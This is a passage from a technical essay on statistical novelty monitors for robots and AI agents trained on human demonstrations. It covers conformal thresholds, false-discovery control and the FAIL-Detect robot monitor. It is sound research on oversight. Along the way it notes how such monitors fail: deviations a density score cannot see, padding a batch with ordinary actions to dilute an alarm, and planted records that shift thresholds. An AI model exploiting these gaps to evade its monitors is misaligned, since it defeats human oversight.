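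A change of coordinates can alter the density ranking in almost any way. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for a positive density on a convex region, and for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score. In other coordinates the density is the same everywhere, so neither the low-density test nor the typicality test can tell any two points apart. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an unusual one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The earlier result that an inverse-density score gives the smallest set of accepted actions also depends on the coordinates, because they determine the size of each set.

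The false alarm guarantee holds in any coordinates, but the test's power may vary greatly between them. A score that is a ratio of two densities avoids this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. For example, the score could divide an action's density under a model of novel behaviour by its density under the demonstrators' distribution. The engineer then has to guess how novel actions are distributed, and the test works best if the guess is right.

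### The case for model error

Zhang and colleagues blame the trained models instead. The true source of CIFAR-10 should never produce a picture of a house number, so a perfect model would give house numbers zero density. Changing the coordinates cannot raise that zero above the positive density of a CIFAR-10 picture.

A finite set of pictures illustrates their explanation of how good models can go wrong. Suppose there are a million genuine pictures, all equally likely, and 100 novel ones that never occur. A perfect model gives each genuine picture a probability of 10^(−6). A slightly wrong model shifts 0.01% of the total probability to the novel pictures. Each novel picture then has probability 10^(−6), while each genuine picture has 0.9999 × 10^(−6), so every novel picture is more likely than every genuine one. Ordinary measures of model quality would hardly change, because the average log-likelihood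 of genuine pictures drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8156 and the model generates a novel picture just once in 10,000 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ model to give particular unfamiliar images a lower likelihood, and it could still give familiar ones a high likelihood. This suggests that the networks can represent a better solution than ordinary training produces.

If novel and familiar examples overlap, however, a more accurate density may not detect novelty better. In another experiment, they treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from it. The second model was less accurate, but it was slightly better at separating the samples from photographs of celebrities. It ranked a random sample as more ordinary than a random celebrity photograph 98% of the time, compared with 96% for the true density.

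The disagreement depends on whether novel examples can lie inside the support. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, and point out that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes this true. Zhang and colleagues assume that pairs such as photographs and house numbers have separate supports, and concede that nobody can test this. For those pictures, model error seems to me the better explanation. Robot actions are a harder case because sensors are noisy and a clumsy human may occasionally produce almost any movement, so an unwanted action can still lie within the demonstrators' support. Even a perfect density model would then not solve the coordinate problem.

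### What familiar examples alone can teach

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score, even one computed from exact knowledge of the demonstrators' distribution, some different distribution produces scores distributed exactly like the familiar ones, apart from degenerate cases. Against that distribution, the test's power equals its false alarm rate. Suppose people's shoulder and elbow deviations are independent and normal, while an agent makes deviations of the same sizes but always in the same direction. The density under the human distribution depends only on the sizes of the deviations, so a density score cannot detect the difference from a single action.

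A larger training set does not remove the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the lowest achievable error, counting both false alarms and misses. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches that minimum as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration. If all pairs are allowed, detection is not learnable except in trivial cases, because the best decision where the distributions overlap depends on the novel distribution, and the training data contain no examples from it.

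Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap, detection remains unlearnable for broad families of classifiers with finite VC dimension, a limit on how many patterns of answers a family can produce. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have finite VC dimension. The paper also shows that if only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one rule comes close to both the fewest possible false alarms and the fewest possible misses against every novel distribution paired with it. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

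Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that separate supports can still be insufficient for detection, even if the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. Detection becomes possible if the supports are more than a known distance τ apart. The Devroye–Wise rule with radius τ then never misses a novel action, and its false alarm rate tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate. If the support also has a known maximum diameter, the number of demonstrations the rule needs is bounded, though by the earlier covering argument this bound can grow exponentially with dimension.

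Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results when the supports are separate and either the familiar or the novel density is smooth enough. A gap between the supports is plausible for photographs and house numbers, but much less so for a grip that holds a plate and one that is a fraction of a newton too weak.

### Bounding misses with a mixed sample

Another way to bound the miss rate is to collect data that contain some novel items, even if nobody knows which ones they are. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) start with a sample of only familiar items and an unlabelled sample in which a share π is novel. Their motivating example is a survey of freshwater insects, where biologists may know roughly what percentage of a catch belongs to species missing from the training data.

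Let F₀(t), F_a(t) and F_m(t) be the shares of familiar, novel and mixed items with novelty scores of at most t. The mixed share is a weighted average, F_m = (1 − π)F₀ + πF_a, so

F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − π)F₀(t)] / π

If the test flags every score above t, F_a(t) is its miss rate. Suppose π is 10%, and 90% of familiar scores and 83% of mixed scores fall below t. Then F_a(t) = (0.83 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 0.20, so the test misses 20% of novel items. The engineer chooses the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is at most a target q.

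Dividing by π magnifies errors. If the mixed share had come out as 0.84 instead of 0.83, the estimated miss rate would have been 30%. Liu and colleagues prove that the true miss rate is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if each of the two samples contains more than

n = ½ · ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

items. For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives the following sizes.

| Share of novel items in the mixed sample | Items needed in each sample |
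|---|---|
| 50% | about 7,900 |
| 20% | about 71,000 |
| 10% | about 315,000 |
| 1% | about 35 million |

The formula is conservative. In simulations with a target detection rate of 98%, 10,000 items per sample and a novel share of 10%, the method caught 97.5% of novel items on average. With 100 items per sample and a novel share of 1%, it caught only 71%.

This method limits the miss rate, whereas conformal detection limits the false alarm rate. The guarantee holds however poor the score is, but the false alarm rate can be anything. A detector whose score ignores the item must flag about 95% of all items to catch 95% of the novel ones. On six standard datasets, Liu and colleagues measured false alarm rates from 3.6% to 26.9%.

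An upper bound on π is enough for the guarantee, provided novel items tend to score at least as high as familiar ones. But a loose bound lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. Overstating π by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The bound cannot come from the scores alone, because some novel items may score exactly like familiar ones.

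For an AI agent, the demonstrations could serve as the clean sample and the agent's past actions as the mixed one. People would have to audit a random selection of those actions to bound π. If they found no novel actions among 300, they could be 95% confident that the share of novel actions was at most about 1%, but the table shows how much data such a small share requires. The formula also assumes that the agent's ordinary actions have the same score distribution as the demonstrators' actions, which would be false if the agent's habits differed slightly from theirs. Future novel actions must also resemble those in the mixed sample. Liu and colleagues say this kind of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose a new kind of novelty.

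### Features from large pretrained models

Detectors from 2025 and 2026 often measure novelty in the features of a large pretrained model instead of computing the likelihood of raw pixels. Two common choices are CLIP, trained on pictures with captions, and DINOv2, trained on many pictures without labels. An engineer can convert each demonstration into features, use the distance to the nearest neighbours as the novelty score, and calibrate the threshold as before. The model's training then determines which differences between pictures count as large.

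Foundation models have improved detection of unfamiliar objects in everyday photographs. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports that they are noticeably better than older methods at finding unfamiliar objects within a scene. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP and DINOv2 beat features from networks trained only on ImageNet by a large margin. In one test that required fine distinctions, nearest-neighbour distance in DINOv2 features missed 17.23% of novel pictures at a false alarm rate of 5%, while the CLIP-based method missed 29.87%. DINOv2 still did poorly on certain categories, which may have been rare in its training data.

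*ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a collection of 3.1 million images for research on novelty detection and tests three CLIP-based detectors on a task involving almonds. These detectors generally did worse than specialised methods on novelties ranging from nearly familiar to extreme and synthetic. The paper concludes that CLIP and similar models cannot be a universal solution because they fail on specialised data unlike their training data.

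Features from a classifier trained only to tell the familiar categories apart have another weakness, because that training doesn't encourage the classifier to represent differences that don't help separate them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), which evaluated 54 pretrained models, criticises detectors built on such classifiers. A robot monitor that used features trained to recognise kitchen objects would have the same weakness. It might flag an unfamiliar pan but give nearly the same score to a gentle grip and one that cracks a plate.

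## One archive, many test actions: how the threshold depends on the number of demonstrations

A robot monitor usually compares every later action with the same calibration set, but the false alarm guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Bates and colleagues give the example of a company that buys an expensive set of clean records and uses it to screen all its future data. If many companies did this, each with its own records, their false alarm rates would average at most α. But one company's rate could be well above α, and would stay there for as long as it used the same records.

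### The false alarm rate of a particular archive

With n demonstrations, the threshold is the calibration score of rank (n+1)(1−α), rounded up and counted from the lowest. Rounding up can bring the average false alarm rate slightly below α. At α = 0.05 with 100 demonstrations, the threshold is the 96th score and the average false alarm rate is 5/101, or 4.95%. At the same α with fewer than 19 demonstrations, the rank is larger than n, so the test can never raise an alarm.

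An engineer might instead choose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the calibration scores exceed. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this doesn't quite guarantee the target, because the calibration set gives only a noisy estimate of the true rate. With 100 demonstrations, five scores would lie above this threshold, and the score of a further human demonstration would exceed it with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. Only four scores lie above the conformal threshold.

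The realised false alarm rate of one archive is the share of all human behaviour that would score above its threshold. The same share can be defined for every calibration score. If the scores are continuous and the demonstrations independent, these shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 99 demonstrations the threshold is the fifth-highest score, so the realised false alarm rate is the fifth-smallest of the 99 shares. In general it is the ℓth smallest of n, where ℓ is α(n+1) rounded down. It follows a Beta(ℓ, n+1−ℓ) distribution, with mean r = ℓ/(n+1) and standard deviation √(r(1−r)/(n+2)).

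| Calibration demonstrations | Threshold at α = 5% | Standard deviation of the realised rate | Range for the middle 80% of archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95th score | 2.2 points | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| 999 | 950th score | 0.7 points | 4.1% to 5.9% |
| 9,999 | 9,500th score | 0.2 points | 4.7% to 5.3% |

One in ten archives of 99 demonstrations therefore has a false alarm rate above 7.9%. Over 10,000 further human actions, such an archive would lead to more than 790 false alarms instead of the expected 500.

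A smaller α needs more data for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues point out that the standard deviation of the realised rate, as a fraction of α, is roughly 1/√(nα), so relative precision depends on nα, the number of calibration scores expected above the threshold. With 1,600 calibration examples and a target of 10%, the realised rate is very unlikely to exceed 12%. With the same archive and a target of 1%, it exceeds 1.5% about 3% of the time.

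### A guarantee for the archive in hand

A calibration-conditional guarantee limits the false alarm rate of the actual archive, with a stated confidence. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that the ordinary conformal test already provides one if the engineer runs it at a stricter level. To have a false alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1−δ, it is enough to run the test at level

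α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For α = 5% and 90% confidence, this formula gives a positive level only with more than 460 demonstrations. With 999 demonstrations, the level is 1.6%.

The formula is simple but stricter than necessary, and Vovk also gives an exact condition for continuous scores. If the threshold is the ℓ-th highest of the n calibration scores, the realised rate exceeds 5% exactly when fewer than ℓ of those scores fall among the most unusual 5% of human behaviour. The number that fall there follows a binomial distribution, so the engineer can look up the largest ℓ that keeps the probability of exceeding 5% to at most 10%. With 99 demonstrations, ℓ is 2, so the threshold moves from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest and the nominal level drops to 2%. The nominal level is 4.1% with 999 demonstrations and 4.7% with 9,999.

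This argument requires independent demonstrations, whereas the average guarantee needs only exchangeability. It also relies on splitting the demonstrations into training and calibration sets. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that no comparable finite-sample guarantee was known for distribution-free methods other than the split method.

### Two schedules for a growing archive

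If the engineer adds every new independent demonstration to the calibration set and keeps α at 5%, the realised false alarm rate becomes more predictable but stays near 5%.

The alternative is to set α to c/(n+1) for a fixed c, so that it shrinks as the archive grows. With c = 5, the threshold is always the fifth-highest calibration score. The false alarm rate averages 5% with 99 demonstrations and 0.005% with 99,999. If the monitor tests each new demonstration before adding it, this schedule produces about 35 false alarms in total as the archive grows from 99 to 99,999, compared with about 5,000 for a fixed α of 5%. The total stays low because the sum of 5/(n+1) grows only logarithmically.

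The shrinking schedule has fewer false alarms because its threshold keeps rising, which also lets more novel actions through. The table gives the approximate power when human scores follow a normal distribution and novel actions' scores have the same spread but a mean three standard deviations higher. It ignores the randomness of the threshold.

| Calibration demonstrations | Fixed α: false alarms | Fixed α: power | α = 5/(n+1): false alarms | α = 5/(n+1): power |
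|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 91% | 5% | 91% |
| 999 | 5% | 91% | 0.5% | 66% |
| 9,999 | 5% | 91% | 0.05% | 39% |
| 99,999 | 5% | 91% | 0.005% | 19% |

Power would not fall to zero if human scores had an upper limit and novel actions scored above it, because the threshold would approach the limit without passing it. But this requires a score that completely separates the two groups, and calibration can't provide that separation. If the score is the distance to the nearest training demonstration and the training set stays fixed, the shrinking schedule enlarges the balls around the training demonstrations until they contain nearly everything people do, along with any other actions within that distance. Devroye and Wise shrank the balls as observations arrived, which is possible only if the training set grows too.

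Under the shrinking schedule, the false alarm rate also remains imprecisely known, however many demonstrations are collected. Only about c scores lie above the threshold, so the rate's relative spread stays near 1/√c, or 45% for c = 5. The spread narrows if α shrinks more slowly. For example, α = 0.5/√(n+1) falls from 5% with 99 demonstrations to 0.5% with 9,999, while the number of scores above the threshold rises from about 5 to about 50. All these calculations assume independent demonstrations, unlike those a robot collects by asking for help when it is unsure. Recording errors or planted records can also easily shift a threshold set by a handful of extreme scores.

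### A 5% chance of any false alarm in 10,000 actions

An engineer whose monitor stops the robot at every alarm may want to limit the probability of even one false alarm over a long period. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The chance of any false alarm among 10,000 human-like actions tested at level α is therefore at most 10,000α. Setting α = 0.000005 keeps this chance at or below 5%.

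The smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/(n+1), so it can raise an alarm at that level only if n + 1 is at least 200,000. With 199,999 calibration examples, the threshold is the highest calibration score. With fewer, a test that meets the union bound's requirement never raises an alarm.

The union bound is nearly exact here. If the 10,000 actions and the n calibration examples are all exchangeable, a threshold at the highest calibration score produces no false alarm exactly when the highest of all n + 10,000 scores is a calibration score. The probability of this is n/(n + 10,000), which reaches 95% at n = 190,000. With 999 demonstrations, the same threshold would produce at least one false alarm with probability 91%.

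Testing whole rollouts doesn't reduce the amount of recording needed. Suppose the 10,000 actions form 100 rollouts of 100 actions, and each rollout's score is that of its most unusual action. The monitor then performs 100 tests and needs 1,999 demonstrated rollouts, which contain 199,900 actions. Testing whole rollouts does allow the actions within a rollout to depend on one another, as long as the rollouts are exchangeable.

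### How a shared archive breaks Fisher's test

Many slightly unusual actions may together be strong evidence that an agent has changed its behaviour, even if none would raise an alarm alone. Fisher's combination test sums −2 ln p over a batch of m actions, where p is each action's p-value. If the p-values were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the sum would follow a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that all the actions in the batch are ordinary when the sum exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution.

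Conformal p-values computed from the same archive aren't independent. If the archive happens to contain few unusual demonstrations, every later action gets a p-value that is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two ordinary items have a correlation of 1/(n+2), and that any transformation, including the logarithm, leaves this correlation unchanged. The correlation is only about 0.001 for n = 1,000 demonstrations, but it applies to every pair, so the variance of Fisher's sum is larger than it would be for independent p-values by a factor of 1 + (m−1)/(n+2). This is roughly 1 + γ, where γ = m/n is the number of test items per calibration item.

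For large samples, the probability of wrongly rejecting an ordinary batch at a nominal 5% approaches

1 − Φ(1.645 / √(1+γ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With three test items per calibration item, 1.645 is divided by 2 and the error is 20.5%. As the batch grows relative to the archive, the error approaches 50%.

These figures are averages over archives. At γ = 3, a tenth of archives have an error of at least 71.7%, so an engineer using one of them would reject most batches of ordinary behaviour. To correct the average error, Bates and colleagues shrink the sum's distance from its expected value, 2m, by a factor of √(1+γ) before comparing the sum with the chi-square distribution. The corrected test still gives no guarantee for any particular archive.

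### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

Someone who reviews alarms by hand may care more about what share of them are worth investigating. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are novel and the other 990 come from the demonstrators' distribution. A test at the 5% level flags about 50 of the ordinary actions. Even if it catches all 10 novel ones, about 83% of its alarms are false.

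The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this rate by using the whole batch of p-values to set the threshold. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k items with the smallest p-values.

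Suppose we test ten actions against 99 calibration demonstrations with a target of 10%. The four smallest p-values are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are at least 0.20. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The fourth p-value meets its limit and no later one does, so the procedure flags the first four actions, even though the first p-value exceeds its own limit. If the other nine p-values had all been at least 0.20, the procedure would not have flagged an action with a p-value of 0.02.

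This procedure works with independent p-values but doesn't require them. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have a form of positive dependence that also suffices, provided the ordinary test items are independent of each other and of the archive. The false discovery rate is then at most α times the share of ordinary items in the batch. Hennhöfer and colleagues ran the procedure on the Shuttle dataset, a standard test for anomaly detectors, with 1,000 calibration items and a target false discovery rate of 20%. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

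The procedure needs the whole batch of actions before it can flag any, so it suits auditing an AI agent's past actions better than deciding whether to allow the next one. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions for data arriving one item at a time are usually more conservative because they can't use later p-values. If all of an agent's habits differ slightly from the demonstrators', no alarm counts as false, so the false discovery rate is zero even if every flagged action is harmless.

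### The smallest p-value and rare novelties

*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) examines how often this combination of conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags anything. No p-value can be below 1/(n+1), so the procedure can flag k items only if 1/(n+1) is at most αk/m. It must therefore flag at least m/(α(n+1)) items or none.

With 1,000 calibration items, 1,000 test items and a target of 10%, this minimum is 10 flagged items. If the batch contains ten novel items and a perfect detector scores them all above every calibration item, the procedure always flags them all. If it contains only five, at least five ordinary items must also get very small p-values before the procedure can flag any. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate that this limits the power to 0.031, however good the detector is. For an audit of 10,000 actions with 999 demonstrations and the same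 target, the minimum is 100.

More calibration data can slightly reduce the power before increasing it. With five novel items in the batch, the highest possible power is 0.363 at 1,750 calibration items and 0.333 at 1,998. In that range, to flag any items, the procedure must flag at least six. At least one ordinary item must therefore be flagged along with the five novel ones, and each added calibration item makes this less likely. At 1,999 calibration items, the minimum drops to five and the highest possible power rises to 1.

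Randomising the p-values removes their lower limit. Without ties, an action that outscores all 99 demonstrations gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.01 instead of exactly 0.01. At α = 0.005, the randomised test flags this action with probability one half, while the unrandomised test never flags it. Deng and Fu (2026) prove in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds if each item gets its own independent random draw and the ordinary items are exchangeable with the calibration set.

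The independence of the draws matters. Giving the smallest draws to the highest scores would prevent chance from making a less unusual action look more suspicious than a more unusual one. But in Deng and Fu's simulation with 19 calibration scores and a target of 5%, it raised the false discovery rate from 2.5% to 31%.

Randomising doesn't add information about the demonstrators. In one of Deng and Fu's examples, with 50 calibration scores and a single test at the 5% level, it raised the power from 37% to 42%, compared with 44% for a test that used the true distribution. With 500 scores it made almost no difference. An operator may also find it hard to justify stopping a robot because of a random number.

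### Why equally accurate detectors differ in power

A common measure of a detector's accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a random novel item gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two simulated detectors, both with an AUROC of 0.9, on batches in which 5% of items were novel. With 1,000 calibration items, 1,000 test items and a target of 10%, one had a power of 0.0002 and the other 0.495.

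The difference comes from the most extreme scores. At a threshold that flags 0.5% of ordinary items, the first detector catches 4% of novel items and the second catches 56%. The first gives most novel items moderately high scores, which is enough for a good AUROC but not for the very small p-values the procedure requires. Knowing the exact distribution of ordinary scores would have raised the powers only to 0.001 and 0.523, so a larger archive would hardly have helped. A third detector had an AUROC of only 0.8 but gave extreme scores to more novel items than the first did, and its power was much higher, at 0.096.

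The same pattern appeared in eight real datasets, each with three detectors. Each batch had 100 items, five of them novel, and the target was again 10%. With 2,000 calibration items, a detector with an AUROC of 0.970 on handwritten digits found 4% of the novel items, while a detector with an AUROC of 0.867 on satellite data found 34%. Across all 24 combinations, power had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with the share of novel items caught at a 0.5% false alarm rate.

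These experiments also show that a test can find nothing because the archive is too small or because the detector is too weak. With 100 calibration items, the smallest possible p-value kept every detector's power at or below 0.026. With 250, that limit disappeared, and the three detectors tested on the Shuttle data reached powers between 0.72 and 0.93, but the other 21 combinations of detector and dataset stayed at or below 0.118. Doubling the archive from 1,000 to 2,000 items never changed the power by more than 0.033, whereas changing the detector on one dataset raised it from 0.032 to 0.250. An engineer can check the limit set by the archive before collecting any novel examples, but needs labelled novel items to check the detector.

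Whether the procedure flags an action also depends on the rest of the batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach kept one novel item and its p-value fixed while they changed the other items. With a strong detector, the procedure flagged the item 75% of the time in a batch of 25 and 45% of the time in a batch of 250. Replacing nine ordinary items in the larger batch with novel ones raised the rate to 70%. An auditor could therefore make an odd action less likely to be flagged by reviewing it with a longer stretch of ordinary behaviour. For this reason, the batch should be fixed before anyone looks at the p-values.

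### What it costs to protect every archive

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee is also an average over archives. Vovk's stricter level alone can't fix this, because it covers one threshold chosen in advance, while the procedure's threshold depends on the data. Bates and colleagues therefore replace each p-value with a larger one, so that, with 90% confidence, the false alarm rates are correct at every threshold at once. Given the archive, the adjusted p-values of independent test items are also independent, so Fisher's test is safe to use on them.

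One version of the adjustment uses the Simes inequality and raises the smallest p-values the least. With 1,000 calibration items, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A cruder bound would add about 0.039 to every p-value.

To test the adjustment, Bates and colleagues simulated 100 practitioners, each with their own 1,000 training items and 1,000 calibration items. Each practitioner screened 100 test sets of 1,000 items, and a tenth of the items were outliers. With ordinary p-values and a target of 10%, the false discovery rate was within the target on average, but too many practitioners exceeded the target. With adjusted p-values, at least 90% of practitioners stayed within it.

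They then repeated the comparison on seven real datasets with up to 2,000 calibration items and a target of 20%. The table shows five of these datasets. The "unlucky" columns give the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Ordinary p-values: average FDR | Ordinary: unlucky FDR | Ordinary: power | Adjusted: unlucky FDR | Adjusted: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
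| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 19.4% | 23.0% | 75.4% | 16.8% | 68.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |

The adjustment barely reduced power where the detector separated outliers clearly, but removed most of it where the detector didn't. On the remaining two datasets, both methods found about 1% of the outliers or fewer. Testing batches of ten items with Fisher's method made the task easier. On the digits, at a target of 10%, adjusted p-values detected 81% of the batches that contained outliers, and ordinary p-values detected 97%.

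Hennhöfer and Preisach found a larger loss of power in a simulation with 1,000 calibration items and 1,000 test items, 50 of them novel. With ordinary p-values, the false discovery rate exceeded its 10% target for 31% of archives. The Simes adjustment cut this to at most 2%, but average power fell from 0.557 to 0.001. The smallest possible adjusted p-value was 0.0046, so the procedure had to flag at least 46 items or none, and only 50 were novel. With 5,000 calibration items, average power was 0.481 with the adjustment and 0.608 without it.

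Even a guarantee for the archive in hand limits only the expected share of false alarms, so the share in any one audit can be higher. The auditor must also set the target in advance. An auditor who starts at 5% and raises the target until there are enough alarms can no longer rely on the final figure.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the actual share of flagged items that are false alarms, and the bound holds for all thresholds at once. The p-values depend only on the ranks of the scores, so the p-values of ordinary items have the same joint distribution whatever the data look like. Song and colleagues simulate this distribution to find a curve that, with 90% probability, stays above the number of ordinary items with p-values below the threshold, wherever the threshold is set. The bound at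 a given threshold is the height of the curve there divided by the number of items flagged.

In a simulation with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test items, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. The auditor may therefore choose a threshold after seeing the results. Because the bound has to cover every threshold, it can be loose at the one the auditor picks.

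## FAIL-Detect: monitoring robots trained on human demonstrations

A robot monitor has to raise its alarm during a run, while someone can still stop the arm, so it can't wait for a whole batch of p-values. It also checks the same run many times, which raises the chance of a false alarm. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robots that learn manual tasks by imitating human demonstrations. At every step, FAIL-Detect computes a novelty score and compares it with a threshold that changes over the course of the task. For a new successful run like those in the calibration set, the chance that the score ever crosses the threshold is at most α.

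The policies are generative models that take the latest camera images and joint positions and generate a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few movements, and then the policy generates a new sequence. These policies fail in many ways. When one tried to put a square nut on a peg, Xu and colleagues saw the nut slip out of the gripper early or late, land on the peg at several tilts, or never leave the table. Since nobody can list every failure beforehand, Xu and colleagues train the monitor without examples of failure.

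### A score learned from demonstrations

Xu and colleagues compared several novelty scores. Their own, logpZO, uses flow matching, which trains a neural network to move between data and random noise along straight lines. Let O be an observation from the demonstrations, written as a list of numbers, and let Z be a list of the same length drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training mixes the two in varying proportions s between 0 and 1,

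O[s] = O + s(Z − O)

and the network f learns to predict the direction Z − O from O[s] and s. To score a new observation, the monitor takes a single step from the data towards the noise and measures the squared length of the result:

Z_O = O + f(O, 0), score = |Z_O|²

Xu and colleagues reason that the network should turn a familiar observation into ordinary noise and place an unfamiliar one further from the center of the noise distribution. They expected this distance to work better than the likelihood of the observation, which requires estimating how much the network stretches volume. That estimate is difficult in high dimensions, and their observations contain between 274 and 6,732 numbers.

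The single-step formula suggests another explanation for why the score works. If training pairs each observation with independent noise, as flow matching usually does, then at s = 0 the network has no information about Z, whose average is zero. Its best prediction of Z − O is therefore −O, so a perfectly trained network would give every familiar observation a score of zero. Under this explanation, the score rises because the network makes larger errors on observations unlike its training data. Random network distillation, the next most accurate score in the simulations, is designed to use such errors. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on the demonstrations, and the score is the difference between their outputs. The false alarm guarantee holds under either explanation because it applies to any fixed score.

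The logpZO score uses observations but not actions. If the robot makes an odd movement in a familiar scene, the score can rise only after the movement has changed the camera images or joint positions.

### Why the whole run is the unit

Suppose each run has 100 steps. An engineer could pool the scores of every step in every calibration run and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. About 5% of steps in later runs would then cross it, but the share of runs with a false alarm would depend on how those steps were spread across runs. If some runs had high scores at every step and the rest had none, about 5% of runs would have a false alarm. If the steps were independent, about 99.4% of runs would (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

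The steps of a run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before and scores typically change as the task proceeds. A score at step 50 is comparable only with scores at step 50 of other runs. The engineer could set a separate threshold for each step at a level of 0.05%. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm in the run would then be at most 5%, but each threshold would need at least 1,999 calibration runs.

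Whole runs can be exchangeable even though their steps are not. If the robot starts each run afresh, with the same policy and the same mix of starting positions, the order of the runs carries no information. FAIL-Detect therefore reduces each run to one number. It uses functional conformal prediction, a method that Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini developed for data in the form of curves. The engineer builds the band as follows:

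1. Divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. From the first, compute the average score μ(t) at each step t and a typical spread s(t) around it.
2. For each run j in the second group, find its largest standardised excess over the average, D_j = max over t of (score_j(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).
3. Sort the N values of D_j from lowest to highest, and let h be the one with rank (N+1)(1−α), rounded up.
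4. During a new run, raise an alarm at the first step where the score exceeds μ(t) + h·s(t).

A new run stays under the band at every step exactly when its largest excess D is at most h. Since the runs are exchangeable and a separate group of runs fixed μ and s, the D values are also exchangeable. By the rank argument, a new successful run stays under the band throughout with probability at least 1 − α. This holds however the steps within a run depend on one another, because each run contributes only its largest excess. At α = 5%, the second group needs only 19 runs.

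A band also catches deviations that a constant threshold would miss. Suppose a robot folds a towel, and the scores of its successful runs average 10 at the start, 20 while it lifts the cloth and 12 at the end, with spreads of 2, 8 and 2. If h is 1.25, the thresholds are 12.5, 30 and 14.5. A score of 25 is allowed during the lift but sets off the alarm at the end, when a successful robot would have put the towel down. A constant threshold of 30 would allow it at both times.

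### Whose runs set the threshold

FAIL-Detect uses the human demonstrations only to train the score, and calibrates the band on the policy's own successful runs. It therefore guarantees that, under the conditions of calibration, the monitor interrupts on average at most 5% of the runs that would succeed if left alone. This guarantee doesn't limit how far the robot may depart from what the demonstrators did.

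Suppose human demonstrations typically reach a maximum score of about 10, and almost none exceeds 13. The policy has learned a jerkier way of folding, and its successful runs typically reach about 20, with 5% above 25. The band, calibrated on these runs, allows a run that reaches 22, although that run is more unusual than almost every human demonstration. If the engineer had calibrated on held-out human demonstrations instead, the threshold would be near 13, and the false alarm guarantee would apply to new human demonstrations. This would be closer to testing whether the robot stays within human demonstrations, but the monitor would stop almost every run, including the successful ones, so it would be useless to someone who wants towels folded.

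Calibrating only on successful runs preserves exchangeability. If all runs are independent, the successful ones are independent draws from the distribution of successful runs. But someone has to decide which runs count as successes. If they check only whether the towel ends up folded, runs that knock over a cup on the way enter the calibration set as normal behaviour.

### Results in simulation and on hardware

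The simulations covered four tasks from Robomimic, a public collection of robot tasks. The robot had to put a square nut on a peg, move a can between bins, pass a hammer from one arm to another, or assemble a frame and hang a tool on it. Xu and colleagues tested each task under familiar conditions and with a disturbance, in which the camera jumped 10 cm upwards early in the run. For policies trained with flow matching, they did 1,000 test runs of each task under familiar conditions and 2,000 with the disturbance. They used between 523 and 693 successful runs to set the width of each band.

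In the hardware tests, a two-armed robot had to either fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of the table, or lift a fallen cup and wipe up the spill. Each setting had at most 50 test runs because people had to supervise them.

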